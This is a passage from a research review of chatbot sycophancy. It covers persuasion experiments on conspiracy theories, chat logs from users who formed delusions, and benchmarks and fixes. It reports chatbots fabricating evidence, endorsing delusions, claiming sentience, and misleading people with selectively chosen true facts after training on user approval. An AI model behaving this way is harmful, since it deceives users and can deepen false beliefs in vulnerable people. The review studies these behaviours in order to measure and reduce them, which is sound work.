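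Neither Iyer nor Hedrih mentions any check that the political "facts" were true. Most probably were, since a chatbot can find plenty of real evidence on either side of gun control. But strictly speaking, the experiment is about claims presented to people as facts, some of which may have been false.

Political questions also have no agreed right answer, so someone whose support for gun control rises from 70 to 73 has not become more mistaken, and the experiments cannot count false beliefs as the vaccine simulation does. The rise in certainty is easier to criticize, because a person who has heard only supporting facts becomes surer of her position despite having learned little about how strong the opposing facts are.

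Participants rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The simulation's trusting user also takes a sycophantic chatbot to be unbiased, but she gives contrary facts their full weight instead of discounting them as biased. Real people's false beliefs may therefore be harder to correct than hers, although the disagreeable chatbots did moderate participants' attitudes somewhat.

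What a chatbot leaves out may also matter in personal disputes. Iyer describes two experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, with 1,604 people in total, in which sycophantic chatbots left users more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers attributed this to the chatbots being less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

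### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues studied claims that are nearly all false. In four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. They then instructed a chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again after the conversation. In the first three studies, the median conversation lasted under six minutes.

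In every study but the third, the instructions explicitly allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The third instead imposed a truth constraint, telling the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The researchers also had another AI system with internet access check the chatbots' factual claims. The table gives the results for people whose chatbot was told to argue for the theory.

| Chatbot | Average change in belief | Share of supporting claims that were false |
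|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed, may lie | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard, may lie | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, standard, truth constraint | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, may lie | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4, may lie | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, may lie | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2, may lie | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The first study had 1,092 participants, the second 814, the third 818 and the fourth 1,272. The fourth study compared the last four models in the table. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which argued for the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

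One participant in the second study was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and made up evidence for it. By the end of the conversation the participant was 99% confident and was calling for collective action. Changes this large were uncommon. In the first study, 7% of the people whose chatbot argued for the theory moved 40 points or more towards it.

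The truth constraint hardly affected the chatbot's ability to argue against conspiracy theories. The chatbot lowered belief by 11.0 points with the constraint and 12.9 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the truth-constrained group was about 11 years younger on average. But if its members had been harder to persuade, they should have resisted both kinds of argument. The similar results against conspiracy theories therefore make it more likely that the constraint made the chatbot less persuasive when it argued for them.

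### Refusals, errors and selected facts

Some of the improvement came from the truth-constrained chatbot failing to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to. Often it began by presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. Since belief rose by 4.6 points overall, it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest.

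That figure can be used to estimate how much of the benefit came from refusals. If the chatbot had always argued for the theory, as persuasively as it did when it complied, the constraint would have cut the effect from 11.9 points to about 7.8. Refusals account for the further drop to 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to refusals, but by this calculation refusals explain a little under half of it. The estimate is rough because the chatbot may have refused most often on theories it would have struggled to support anyway.

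The remaining effect could have come from selected true facts or from false claims the chatbot made despite the constraint. Truth-constrained conversations had about 12 checkable claims each. If 5.9% of these were false, the chatbot made roughly seven false claims for every ten conversations. But these errors do not seem to account for most of the effect, because belief still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of the truth-constrained conversations, slightly more than the average for all of them.

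Costello and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot arguing that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals could truthfully say that governments have paid for cloud seeding and that aircraft trails sometimes last for hours.

This is the most plausible reading of the evidence, but it isn't certain, because the researchers did not assign accuracy at random within the study. The most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more truth in them. That could explain only a limited part of the result, since an automated check rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true.

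The fourth study gives another reason to doubt that chatbots must lie to persuade people. Of the three models that mostly followed their instructions, Claude had by far the smallest share of false claims and the largest effect on belief. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a larger share of false claims did not guarantee more persuasion.

GPT-4o's instructions in the third study were also stricter than the rule that limits a factual sycophant. It had to use accurate and truthful *arguments* and aim for logical accuracy as well as persuasion. A model that followed these instructions would avoid some misleading selections of facts as well as false statements, so a rule against false statements alone might have reduced the effect by less than two thirds.

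After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft went down to 10%. Rebuttals would be less effective against a chatbot that had made hardly any false claims. The correction would have to supply the facts that the chatbot had left out.

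People were also more cautious about repeating a theory than about believing it. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When Claude had argued for the theory, the share who would publicly support it rose by only 8.8 points, which was not quite statistically significant. When chatbots had argued against it, the share fell by 23.9 points. Users in Konigsberg's simulation pass on whatever they come to believe, so the simulation may overstate how far a false belief spreads from chatbot users to other people.

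### Why both results can be right

Political views and conspiracy theories differ in how many true facts support them. Suppose that true facts about gun control are evenly split between the two sides. A chatbot with two facts to choose from would then have at least one that supports the user 75% of the time. If 95% of the true facts about a conspiracy theory count against it, the same chatbot would have a supportive fact only about 10% of the time. A truth constraint would therefore limit the chatbot much more on the conspiracy theory than on gun control. Persuasion would still be possible, because a chatbot that knew 50 facts about the theory would have at least one supportive fact 92% of the time.

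Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested persuasion when few facts were available. Within days of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, they had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about each event. It lowered belief by about 7 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic. GPT-4o had lowered belief in older theories by 11 to 13 points, and a smaller effect here would be expected if persuasion depends on facts. But the comparison is loose because these participants already leaned towards the theories. The effect was also about the same for both events, although more was known about Kirk's killer.

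In the same experiments, some people read a fixed list of the known facts. Their belief fell only about one point more than that of people who had the unrelated chat. Choosing points that answer a person's own reasons and discussing them with her seems to have added a lot. A sycophantic chatbot has the same advantage, because it learns which claims the user already finds convincing.

Real conversations also changed people's beliefs much less than the simulation would suggest. When the truth-constrained chatbot did argue for the theory, its dozen or so claims raised belief by about 7.8 points, for example from 50% to 58%. Twelve misleading facts in a row would make the simulated trusting user 99% sure. Real participants evidently gave each claim far less weight than the simulated user does, either because they suspected the chatbot or because they found the facts weak.

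The experiments provide little evidence about what happens over weeks. If every conversation multiplied a person's odds by as much as that one did, her confidence would rise from 50% to 99% after about 15 conversations. A chatbot limited to the truth might run out of new facts before then, or she might start to believe its claims more readily. Neither group of researchers tested these possibilities.

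Costello and colleagues' chatbots argued for a fixed conclusion, whatever the participant thought. With the vaccine simulation's settings, such a chatbot misleads the trusting user far more often than a factual sycophant does, so their third study may overstate how dangerous a factual sycophant is to an undecided person. The comparison is different for someone who already leans towards a false theory, because the sycophant then pushes in the same direction as the persuader.

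Refusals widen the gap between the experiments and ordinary use further. GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and declined outright in another 15.6%. It had an explicit instruction to mislead, which a model can recognize and reject. A user who says she is worried about vaccines and wants to know more gives no such instruction, and a chatbot might well classify three true reports of side effects as a helpful answer. In the number puzzle, players did badly with OpenAI's slightly earlier GPT-5.1 even though it had no instruction to mislead them.

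Rathje and colleagues' third experiment is closer to the factual sycophant, because its chatbot sided with the user and gave one-sided facts in support. In Costello and colleagues' third study, the researchers chose which side the chatbot argued. But that study is the better guide to how much the truth constraint helps, because it includes both the constraint and false claims, which the political experiments lack. It suggests that the constraint helps substantially when the evidence is mostly on one side. Rathje and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect the same on a question with good evidence for both sides.

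### Selected arguments in thirty kinds of decision

In a later experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) measured how selective a chatbot's arguments were and then made them more selective. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made the decision with no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one whose instructions made it more sycophantic.

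The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, so about 62% of its arguments supported that leaning. If an argument counts the same as a fact, this is about as one-sided as the factual sycophant in the vaccine simulation when it flatters an undecided user half the time.

Two trusting users who kept voicing opposite opinions to such a chatbot would drift apart. But real participants with opposite leanings made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers the economists surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive choices further apart.

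Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery and allow for it, as the warned user in the model does. Consistent with this, they found that the views of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of other people. Costello and colleagues likewise found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. Some tasks had a correct answer, and on these the chatbot made people more accurate. Someone who learns the right number can use it even if the chatbot has praised her first guess.

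The more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence but did not push choices further apart than they were without a chatbot. It was much more sycophantic than the products people use. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, the average level of sycophancy was close to that of their ordinary chatbot. In the political experiment, GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. Together, these results suggest that a brief chat with a typical chatbot does not usually entrench people's views.

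The experiment is weaker evidence about delusional spiraling because few people have a deep conviction about how to divide money with a stranger, and each task involved a single conversation. It also cannot isolate the effect of selecting facts, because the more sycophantic chatbot was also more flattering and the researchers did not limit either version to true statements.

The number puzzle is still the closest to an experiment that varies the selection of examples while keeping them all true, since both the confirming and the random examples obeyed the rule. To repeat it with a belief that matters, researchers could collect verified facts about a false claim and randomly assign people to one of two chatbots. Both would use only those facts, but one would choose them at random and the other would choose those that best fit the view the person had just expressed.

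## Chat logs from users who formed delusions

Inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, so evidence about real spirals comes from people who have already been through one. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users who reported psychological harm. Sycophancy was pervasive in these logs, as the simulation assumes. But the chatbots endorsed delusional ideas outright in every log, so they behaved more like the model's fabricating sycophant than its factual one.

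### The sample and the coding

The researchers found participants through an online survey, the Human Line Project and journalists who had covered some of the cases. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Nine of the remaining logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of traveling faster than light, and nine involved a belief that the chatbot was sentient. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

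After reading the logs, the team defined 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as praise or a claim to be sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored each message against the relevant codes, with the three preceding messages as context. One person supplied 31% of the messages, so the percentages below are averages across participants.

To check the model's coding, three people judged each of 560 messages. The model missed only 8 of the 191 cases that most of the judges marked as positive, but they rejected 116 of the 299 cases it flagged. The model therefore tends to overcount, much more for some codes than for others.

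| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarized what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
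| Dismissed counter-evidence | 2.7% | None flagged |

If people had checked every "grand significance" flag and confirmed only 4 in 13, the true rate would be about 12%, not 37.5%. The checks are too small to correct the figures precisely, but the rates for praise and for claims of sentience are clearly more reliable than the others.

Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, although a chart caption in the same paper gives more than 70%. Both figures depend on a broad definition of sycophancy that includes reassurance and summaries of the user's own words. A user might mistake such a summary for independent support, even though it contains no new evidence.

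### Praise, invention and selection

In the logs, the chatbots often praised users and made things up. Every participant received at least five messages in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion, which the researchers define as an idea that is impossible or extremely implausible. A chatbot that stated only truths could not have sent those messages. The logs therefore include no spiral sustained by true facts alone, and they can't show whether one would have happened.

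The chat logs provide much less evidence about selection. Only the code for dismissing counter-evidence mentions cherry-picking, and it applies only when the chatbot explicitly plays evidence down. In one example from the codebook, a first test of the user's idea had failed, and the chatbot replied that this did not mean the idea was wrong. The reply was strictly true, but it played down the result. If a chatbot never mentioned the evidence against an idea, coders would have nothing to mark. The low rate of 2.7% is therefore weak evidence that selection was rare.

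Researchers could look for such omissions by asking the same model a neutral version of a question from a log and comparing the facts in the two answers. Brooks did roughly this when he described his theory to Gemini as a hypothetical.

### Whether the chatbots influenced the users

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the logs show only that delusional people say delusional things and chatbots echo them. They used nearly the same set of messages, from 19 people, and labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. They estimated how much the user and the chatbot each influenced the other's later messages and their own.

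They then removed the chatbot's influence on the user and refitted the model. The fit was much worse, with a test statistic of 2,988. Anything above about 16 would have been significant at the 0.1% level.

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
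| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths are in log-odds, so an average of 0.38 means that the chatbot's earlier messages raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by almost half. The chatbot's earlier messages also roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message from the chatbot itself. Users' effect on chatbots was strong at first, but after about two turns it was weaker than the chatbots' effect on users.

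Influence ran in both directions in the real logs, which supports the feedback loop in the simulation. But the simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, and that route of influence had the lowest average in the logs, though its margin of error overlaps with those of two others. Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did more to sustain delusions than sycophancy did.

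The method shows that one side's messages help to predict the other's, but not that they cause them. A developing manic episode or a shared role-play could make both sides' messages more delusional over the same period. The labeling may also exaggerate the link. The model that labeled a user's message had the chatbot's previous one as context, so it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous reply delusional if it followed a delusional message. The study also can't locate a tipping point like the simulation's, because a message that endorses a delusion doesn't show how confident its writer is.

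### How often chatbots are sycophantic

Whether a false belief can sustain itself in the simulation depends on the sycophancy rate, π. Chandra and colleagues take their estimate of 50% to 70% from *SycEval*, in which Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged the answers. *SycEval* counted any switch between right and wrong as sycophancy, which happened in 58% of cases. The chatbot went from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases, and from right to wrong in only 14.7%.

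Three quarters of the "sycophantic" changes were therefore corrections. A correction alone isn't enough to tell whether the challenge exposed a mistake or the chatbot gives in to every challenge, including when its answer is right. The 14.7% figure also understates how often the chatbots abandoned right answers, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was already wrong. If half of the first answers were right, for example, the chatbots abandoned about 29% of their right answers.

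Whether a strong false belief lasts depends heavily on which figure is used for π. If π is 50% or more, the belief can sustain itself even when a truthful chatbot has only two facts to choose from each round. If π is 15%, the belief tends to fade even with a chatbot that fabricates, because the threshold for that chatbot is about 17%.

Later work suggests that the test's result also depends on which model marks the answers. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, repeated the test on 400 questions with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, using the strongest form of challenge, which included a made-up citation. GPT-4o marked 23.2% of the answers as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 10.0% of the same answers, or 40, as sycophantic. The researchers' own automated judge, which read each exchange as a whole, classified 20 of those 40 as not sycophantic. Nine were valid corrections,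 and in the other eleven the chatbot had only reworded a correct answer.

Pulipaka and colleagues also built a harder test, in which a simulated user applies pressure over five messages, for instance by insisting without new evidence. Eight recent models behaved sycophantically in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 such conversations. These figures count conversations, and one sycophantic reply out of five is enough to fail, so they are not comparable to the estimate of π. A failure rate of 64% could mean that as few as 13% of replies were sycophantic. While building the test, the researchers also favored scenarios that one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed.

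One of their rules comes close to covering selection, because it requires a chatbot to hold evidence for and against the user's view to the same standard. On average, models broke this rule in 18% of the conversations and gave in to pressure without new evidence in 33%.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured selection more directly, and their result is the best support for a high π. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favored the user's leaning. As calculated earlier, its balance of arguments matches that of a factual sycophant with π at about 50%. This estimate is within the range Chandra and colleagues chose, but it comes from everyday economic decisions, not conversations about delusions.

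It is hard to say whether newer models are less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy across 102 other models. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) found that sycophancy rose sharply between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and that the best Gemini 3.0 model only returned to the level of the best 2.0 model. Keough's evidence is weaker because a Gemini model did the scoring and three of the five people who checked it were Keough's relatives.

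Instructions can also change a single model's rate. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. The same instruction made most of the models more likely to ignore or dismiss feelings that users had shared. So no single value of π describes "leading chatbots", and the simulation's results are more useful as a range than as a prediction for any one product.

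### Other explanations of the spirals

Sycophancy may not be the main reason these people formed delusions, since some of them may already have been vulnerable. In 15 of the 19 logs, the user mentioned having a mental disorder in at least five messages. But Moore and colleagues counted self-diagnoses and conditions such as ADHD, and they had no official diagnoses. They also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. Those patients were already in psychiatric care, whereas Torres had no history of mental illness.

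Isolation was similarly common, and in 16 logs the user repeatedly wrote of feeling alone or cut off. It could contribute to a spiral by removing people who would disagree, but it could also result from one, as when Torres cut ties with his family. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from the logs how much either factor matters, because many heavy users who never form a delusion may also mention a diagnosis or feel lonely.

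Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested long sessions in *SPINE* by having a language model play a user who never gives up a false belief, such as that stoplights detect cars by weight. A chatbot failed if it stated the falsehood as fact. Four commercial models failed on 25% to 51% of 100 questions within 5 turns, and on 65% to 97% within 25 turns. These totals include a few questions that the models got wrong from the start.

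A longer conversation gives the user more chances to succeed, so the total number of failures would rise even if the chatbot's resistance never weakened. With Claude Sonnet 5, 58 conversations had not failed after 5 turns, and 20 of them failed in the next 5. Of the 38 that remained after 10 turns, only 12 failed in the next 15. So there is little sign that the chatbot's resistance weakened steadily, although the conversations that lasted longer may have been about facts on which it had higher confidence. This is a stress test because the user is relentless, but ChatGPT had far more than 25 chances to fail in Brooks's 300 hours of conversation.

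In most of these failures, the models had the correct information available but stated the falsehood anyway. Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the correct position appeared in that reasoning in 50% to 89% of the failures that Tang and colleagues analyzed.

The chatbots' human-like manner may also matter. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 repeatedly expressed romantic interest in it. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot sent a romantic message. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both written such messages and stayed longer.

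Most of these explanations are compatible with the simulation. A vulnerable person might start out closer to the false belief, an isolated one would hear fewer outside facts, and a long session adds rounds. A person who feels loved by a chatbot may also be slower to distrust it. But the model doesn't represent delusions that begin as fiction. One participant began writing a screenplay with a chatbot, had it play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings for it after it produced love letters.

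## What hallucination fixes leave undone

The chatbots in the logs stated many falsehoods, so preventing these would have removed much of what encouraged those users. But retrieval, citation, training for factual accuracy and declining when unsure all still let a chatbot select which facts to present. Chandra and colleagues compare the factual sycophant to a chatbot that retrieves documents and cites its sources but has still been trained to win users' approval.

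### How each fix works

A retrieval system turns the user's message into a search query. It usually converts the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and looks for the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. It then gives the language model passages from the best matches.

Selection can enter at every step. If a user writes that she is scared of the flu shot and asks what can go wrong, the system will search for things that go wrong. The collection it searches may hold many news stories about bad reactions and few about people who had none. A passage can also mislead when it is taken out of its document. Suppose a trial found that 30% of people had headaches after a vaccine and 29% had them after a salt water injection. If the search returns only the sentence with the 30%, the chatbot can quote it accurately and leave the user thinking that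 the vaccine causes headaches in almost a third of people. The model also selects which passages to mention and how to word them.

The search can favor the user's view even if nobody trained the chatbot to please her, because documents that express similar worries also tend to use similar words. Models also give search results a lot of weight. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took exam questions that four recent models had answered correctly and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. A result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive.

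Citation checks test whether a source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. They address a real problem, since *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models invented between 6% and over 90% of their citations. But these checks cover only the sources in the answer, so they can't reveal the ones the chatbot left out.

To train a model for factual accuracy, a developer can split its answers into claims, check each one against a reference and reward the model for the share that are correct. An answer with three true reassuring claims then scores the same as one with three true alarming claims. If the developer also trains the model on human ratings, the model learns to prefer whichever of the two answers people rate higher. This combined training eliminates agreeable falsehoods but still favors the most agreeable true answers.

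A chatbot can be designed to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and withhold it below some threshold. This doesn't stop it from selecting among the facts it is sure of, and could even make the selection worse. The chatbot may be certain that a particular patient went to hospital after a flu shot, because a newspaper reported it, but much less certain whether the shot raises the risk of illnesses like the patient's. If it states only what it is sure of, it will mention the patient without addressing whether the shot raises the risk.

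These techniques are still useful. Truthfulness reduced spiraling in the simulation, and an instruction to be accurate cut the conspiracy persuader's effect by almost two thirds. The techniques also make selective use of evidence easier to detect, because a reader can compare a real source with the rest of the evidence.

### Two questions about the flu shot

Suppose a collection holds ten true reports on flu shot safety, six reassuring and four worrying, each as informative as a fact in the vaccine simulation. One user says she is afraid of the shot and asks what she should know. Another says he gets it every year and asks the same question. The chatbot gives each user three facts with citations.

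| | Answer to the fearful user | Answer to the confident user |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A child had a severe allergic reaction; a patient went to hospital a week after the shot; one clinic saw more fevers than usual | A study found no link between vaccines and autism; a large trial found no serious side effects; most children had only a sore arm |
| False statements | None | None |
| Citations that support their sentence | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
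| Worrying facts | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| An undecided reader's confidence afterwards that the shot is safe | 23% | 77% |

The last row applies to a reader who treats the three facts as a random sample. A reader who saw all ten reports would be 69% confident that the shot is safe.

A fact-checker who reads the answers sentence by sentence will find no errors in either. The bias appears only when someone compares them, because the users asked the same question and got no facts in common. If the chatbot had picked three reports at random for each user, the chance of it giving her only worrying facts and him only reassuring ones would have been about 1 in 180. One such pair is suspicious, and the same pattern on a few other topics would leave little doubt of bias. Each user sees only one answer, but the company that runs the chatbot can compare them.

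Checking answers one at a time can also miss sycophancy in practice. In the audit of Gemini models, Keough found that 1,658 responses (18.78%) received a passing verdict despite scoring high for sycophancy.

### Training on approval increases misleading truths

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model more likely to palter, or mislead people with true statements. Their main test used 1,200 scenarios in a simulated shop. A customer sees only the prices of three products and asks an AI assistant about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The assistant has some or all of the product details. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction.

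After the training, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, but paltering rose by 57.8%. It rose by 7.9% in a separate test of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, and by 4.1% in another on political questions.

Paltering also did more harm after the training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each fault reduced the value customers got from their purchases, holding the other faults constant. Before the training, paltering reduced that value by 0.49 points on the paper's scale, and unverified claims reduced it by a similar 0.58. Afterwards, the reductions were 0.89 for paltering and 0.53 for unverified claims, so misleading customers with true statements had become the most harmful of the four faults in the study.

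The training also increased outright falsehoods. When the product lacked the feature, the share of one model's answers that claimed otherwise rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The experiment therefore can't show how training for approval affects a model that is unable to lie. Such a model might palter even more, since it would have few other ways to please a disappointed customer, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

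The exact figures for paltering are uncertain because another language model labeled the answers. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time across the four faults. But the raters barely agreed with each other, which suggests that misleading truths are hard to recognize even when people are looking for them.

### Benchmarks and developers' rules

In an April 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues examined 50 benchmarks that test language models for deception. All 50 test for fabrication, and nine test for omission. Three touch on true but misleading statements, but none focuses on them. Shi and colleagues explain that tests for omission and misleading truths are difficult to build, because researchers have to specify what the answer should have included or judge what readers will infer.

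*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) filled part of the gap two months later. In each of its 160 scenarios, a model gets three favorable and three adverse facts about a decision and writes a short summary for the person who has to decide. It writes one summary under neutral instructions and another in a role such as a financial adviser whose employer wants more people to invest. The facts and their order stay the same.

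The twelve model versions tested rarely left out more adverse facts in the second role. On average, GPT-5.4 did not change which facts it included, and the largest change, in Llama 3.1 8B, was about one fact in every eleven scenarios. Instead, the models changed the order and wording of the facts. DeepSeek v4 with extended reasoning changed these the most. It became 17 points more likely to put a favorable fact before an adverse one, and its score for wording that favored the employer rose by 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, calling a cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small.

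This offers only limited reassurance about selection, because six facts fit easily into a summary and there is little need to drop any. A chatbot that answers from the web or from its training has to leave out nearly everything. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot had no list of facts, and its arguments clearly favored the user's leaning. The difference suggests that giving the model a short, balanced list of facts and asking it to summarize them all could partly remedy the problem.

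Developers' rules cover more than most of the benchmarks do. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, prohibits creating false impressions through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec treat "lying by omission" as a way to mislead users and say that a model must not steer them by leaving out certain viewpoints. These rules would prohibit both flu-shot answers, but finding out whether models follow them requires testing.

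### Swapping the user's opinion

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a model's support for a claim follows the user's. For each of 349 factual claims, language models wrote 32 messages, some credulous and some skeptical, without adding new evidence. Two models then estimated how confident in the claim each message sounded, and how confident each reply sounded. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

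log-odds of the reply = a + b × log-odds of the user's message

The score is the average of b across claims, multiplied by 100. A score of zero means the reply doesn't depend on the user's opinion, and 20 means it moves about a fifth as far as the opinion does.

The leading models of August 2026 scored from about zero, for Claude Fable 5, to 28, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 would sound undecided about a claim when the user did, a score of 28 means it would sound about 60% sure when the user sounded 80% sure, and about 40% sure when the user sounded 20% sure.

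Every model deferred more when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a leaflet to warn parents about the flu shot. The researchers counted only tasks where the model should have questioned the claim. On these, the leading models scored between 17 and 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. The exact scores depend on which model writes the messages. In ordinary conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher with one writer model's messages than with the other's, but the ranking hardly changed.

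This test measures how confident a reply sounds, but the flu-shot answers differ in which facts they include. A tester could send the same pairs of messages and record which facts each reply includes. That would still miss a chatbot that gave every user the same three worrying facts, because its answer wouldn't change with the user's opinion. To catch this, the tester would also need to compare the answer with a fixed set of evidence, as Giannouris and colleagues do.

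### Hiding the user's opinion

Telling a chatbot not to be sycophantic is the easiest remedy, but it works inconsistently. Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, which eliminated most of the failures in some of them. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), however, a similar instruction made Llama more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user.

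*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar problems in disputes between the user and another party. GPT-4.1 favored the user. Telling it to ignore who the user was reduced this bias only slightly, and telling it not to be sycophantic made it favor the other party. The paper's alternative, self-blinding, lets the model see the answer it would give without knowing which party was the user.

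A chatbot could apply the same idea to its searches. Before searching, it would rewrite both flu-shot messages as a neutral question about benefits and risks, so that both users' answers drew on the same documents. It would have to remove only the user's opinion and keep relevant details, such as a past allergic reaction to a vaccine. This would be harder with someone like Brooks, whose question about his theory was difficult to separate from his belief in it.

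Hiding the user's opinion from the search isn't enough to prevent spiraling if the model that writes the answer still sees it. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the two facts the chatbot finds each round never depend on what the user has said. The harm comes afterwards, when the factual sycophant chooses which one to report. If it had to report both, the user would get an impartial sample, and her risk of a catastrophic spiral would fall to the baseline.

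### Counter-evidence and false balance

On most real questions, a chatbot finds too many facts to report them all. It could follow a weaker rule and always include some evidence against the user's view. If it gave one fact for each side, the two flu-shot users would get matching answers, but both would get the impression that the evidence is evenly split when it is six to four. The distortion grows as the evidence becomes more one-sided. If 95 of 100 facts count against a conspiracy theory, giving both sides equal space makes the theory look far better supported than it is.

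The chatbot could avoid this by describing the evidence as a whole. For example, it could tell both users that six of the ten reports were reassuring and four were worrying, and give the strongest from each side. Since real facts differ in strength, it should also say how many people had the shot without going to hospital.

Such answers would be longer, and people may not finish them. The order of the facts would then matter more, because a reader who stops after two sentences learns only what the chatbot put first. The models that Giannouris and colleagues tested tended to put favorable facts earlier when they had something to promote, so a complete answer could still mislead someone who doesn't finish it.

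### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A model that has to follow these rules may still be rewarded for pleasing users. *Position* (2026) argues that when human ratings reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement of the user's beliefs, and that developers should optimize for users' well-being instead. A chatbot that offered support without endorsement could tell the fearful user that many people are nervous about injections without implying that the danger is real.

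In an early method, described in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), researchers trained Google's PaLM models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth. Afterwards, the models repeated the user's answer less often and no longer agreed with wrong opinions about sums. This training teaches a model to give the right answer when the user has the wrong one, but not which true facts to include.

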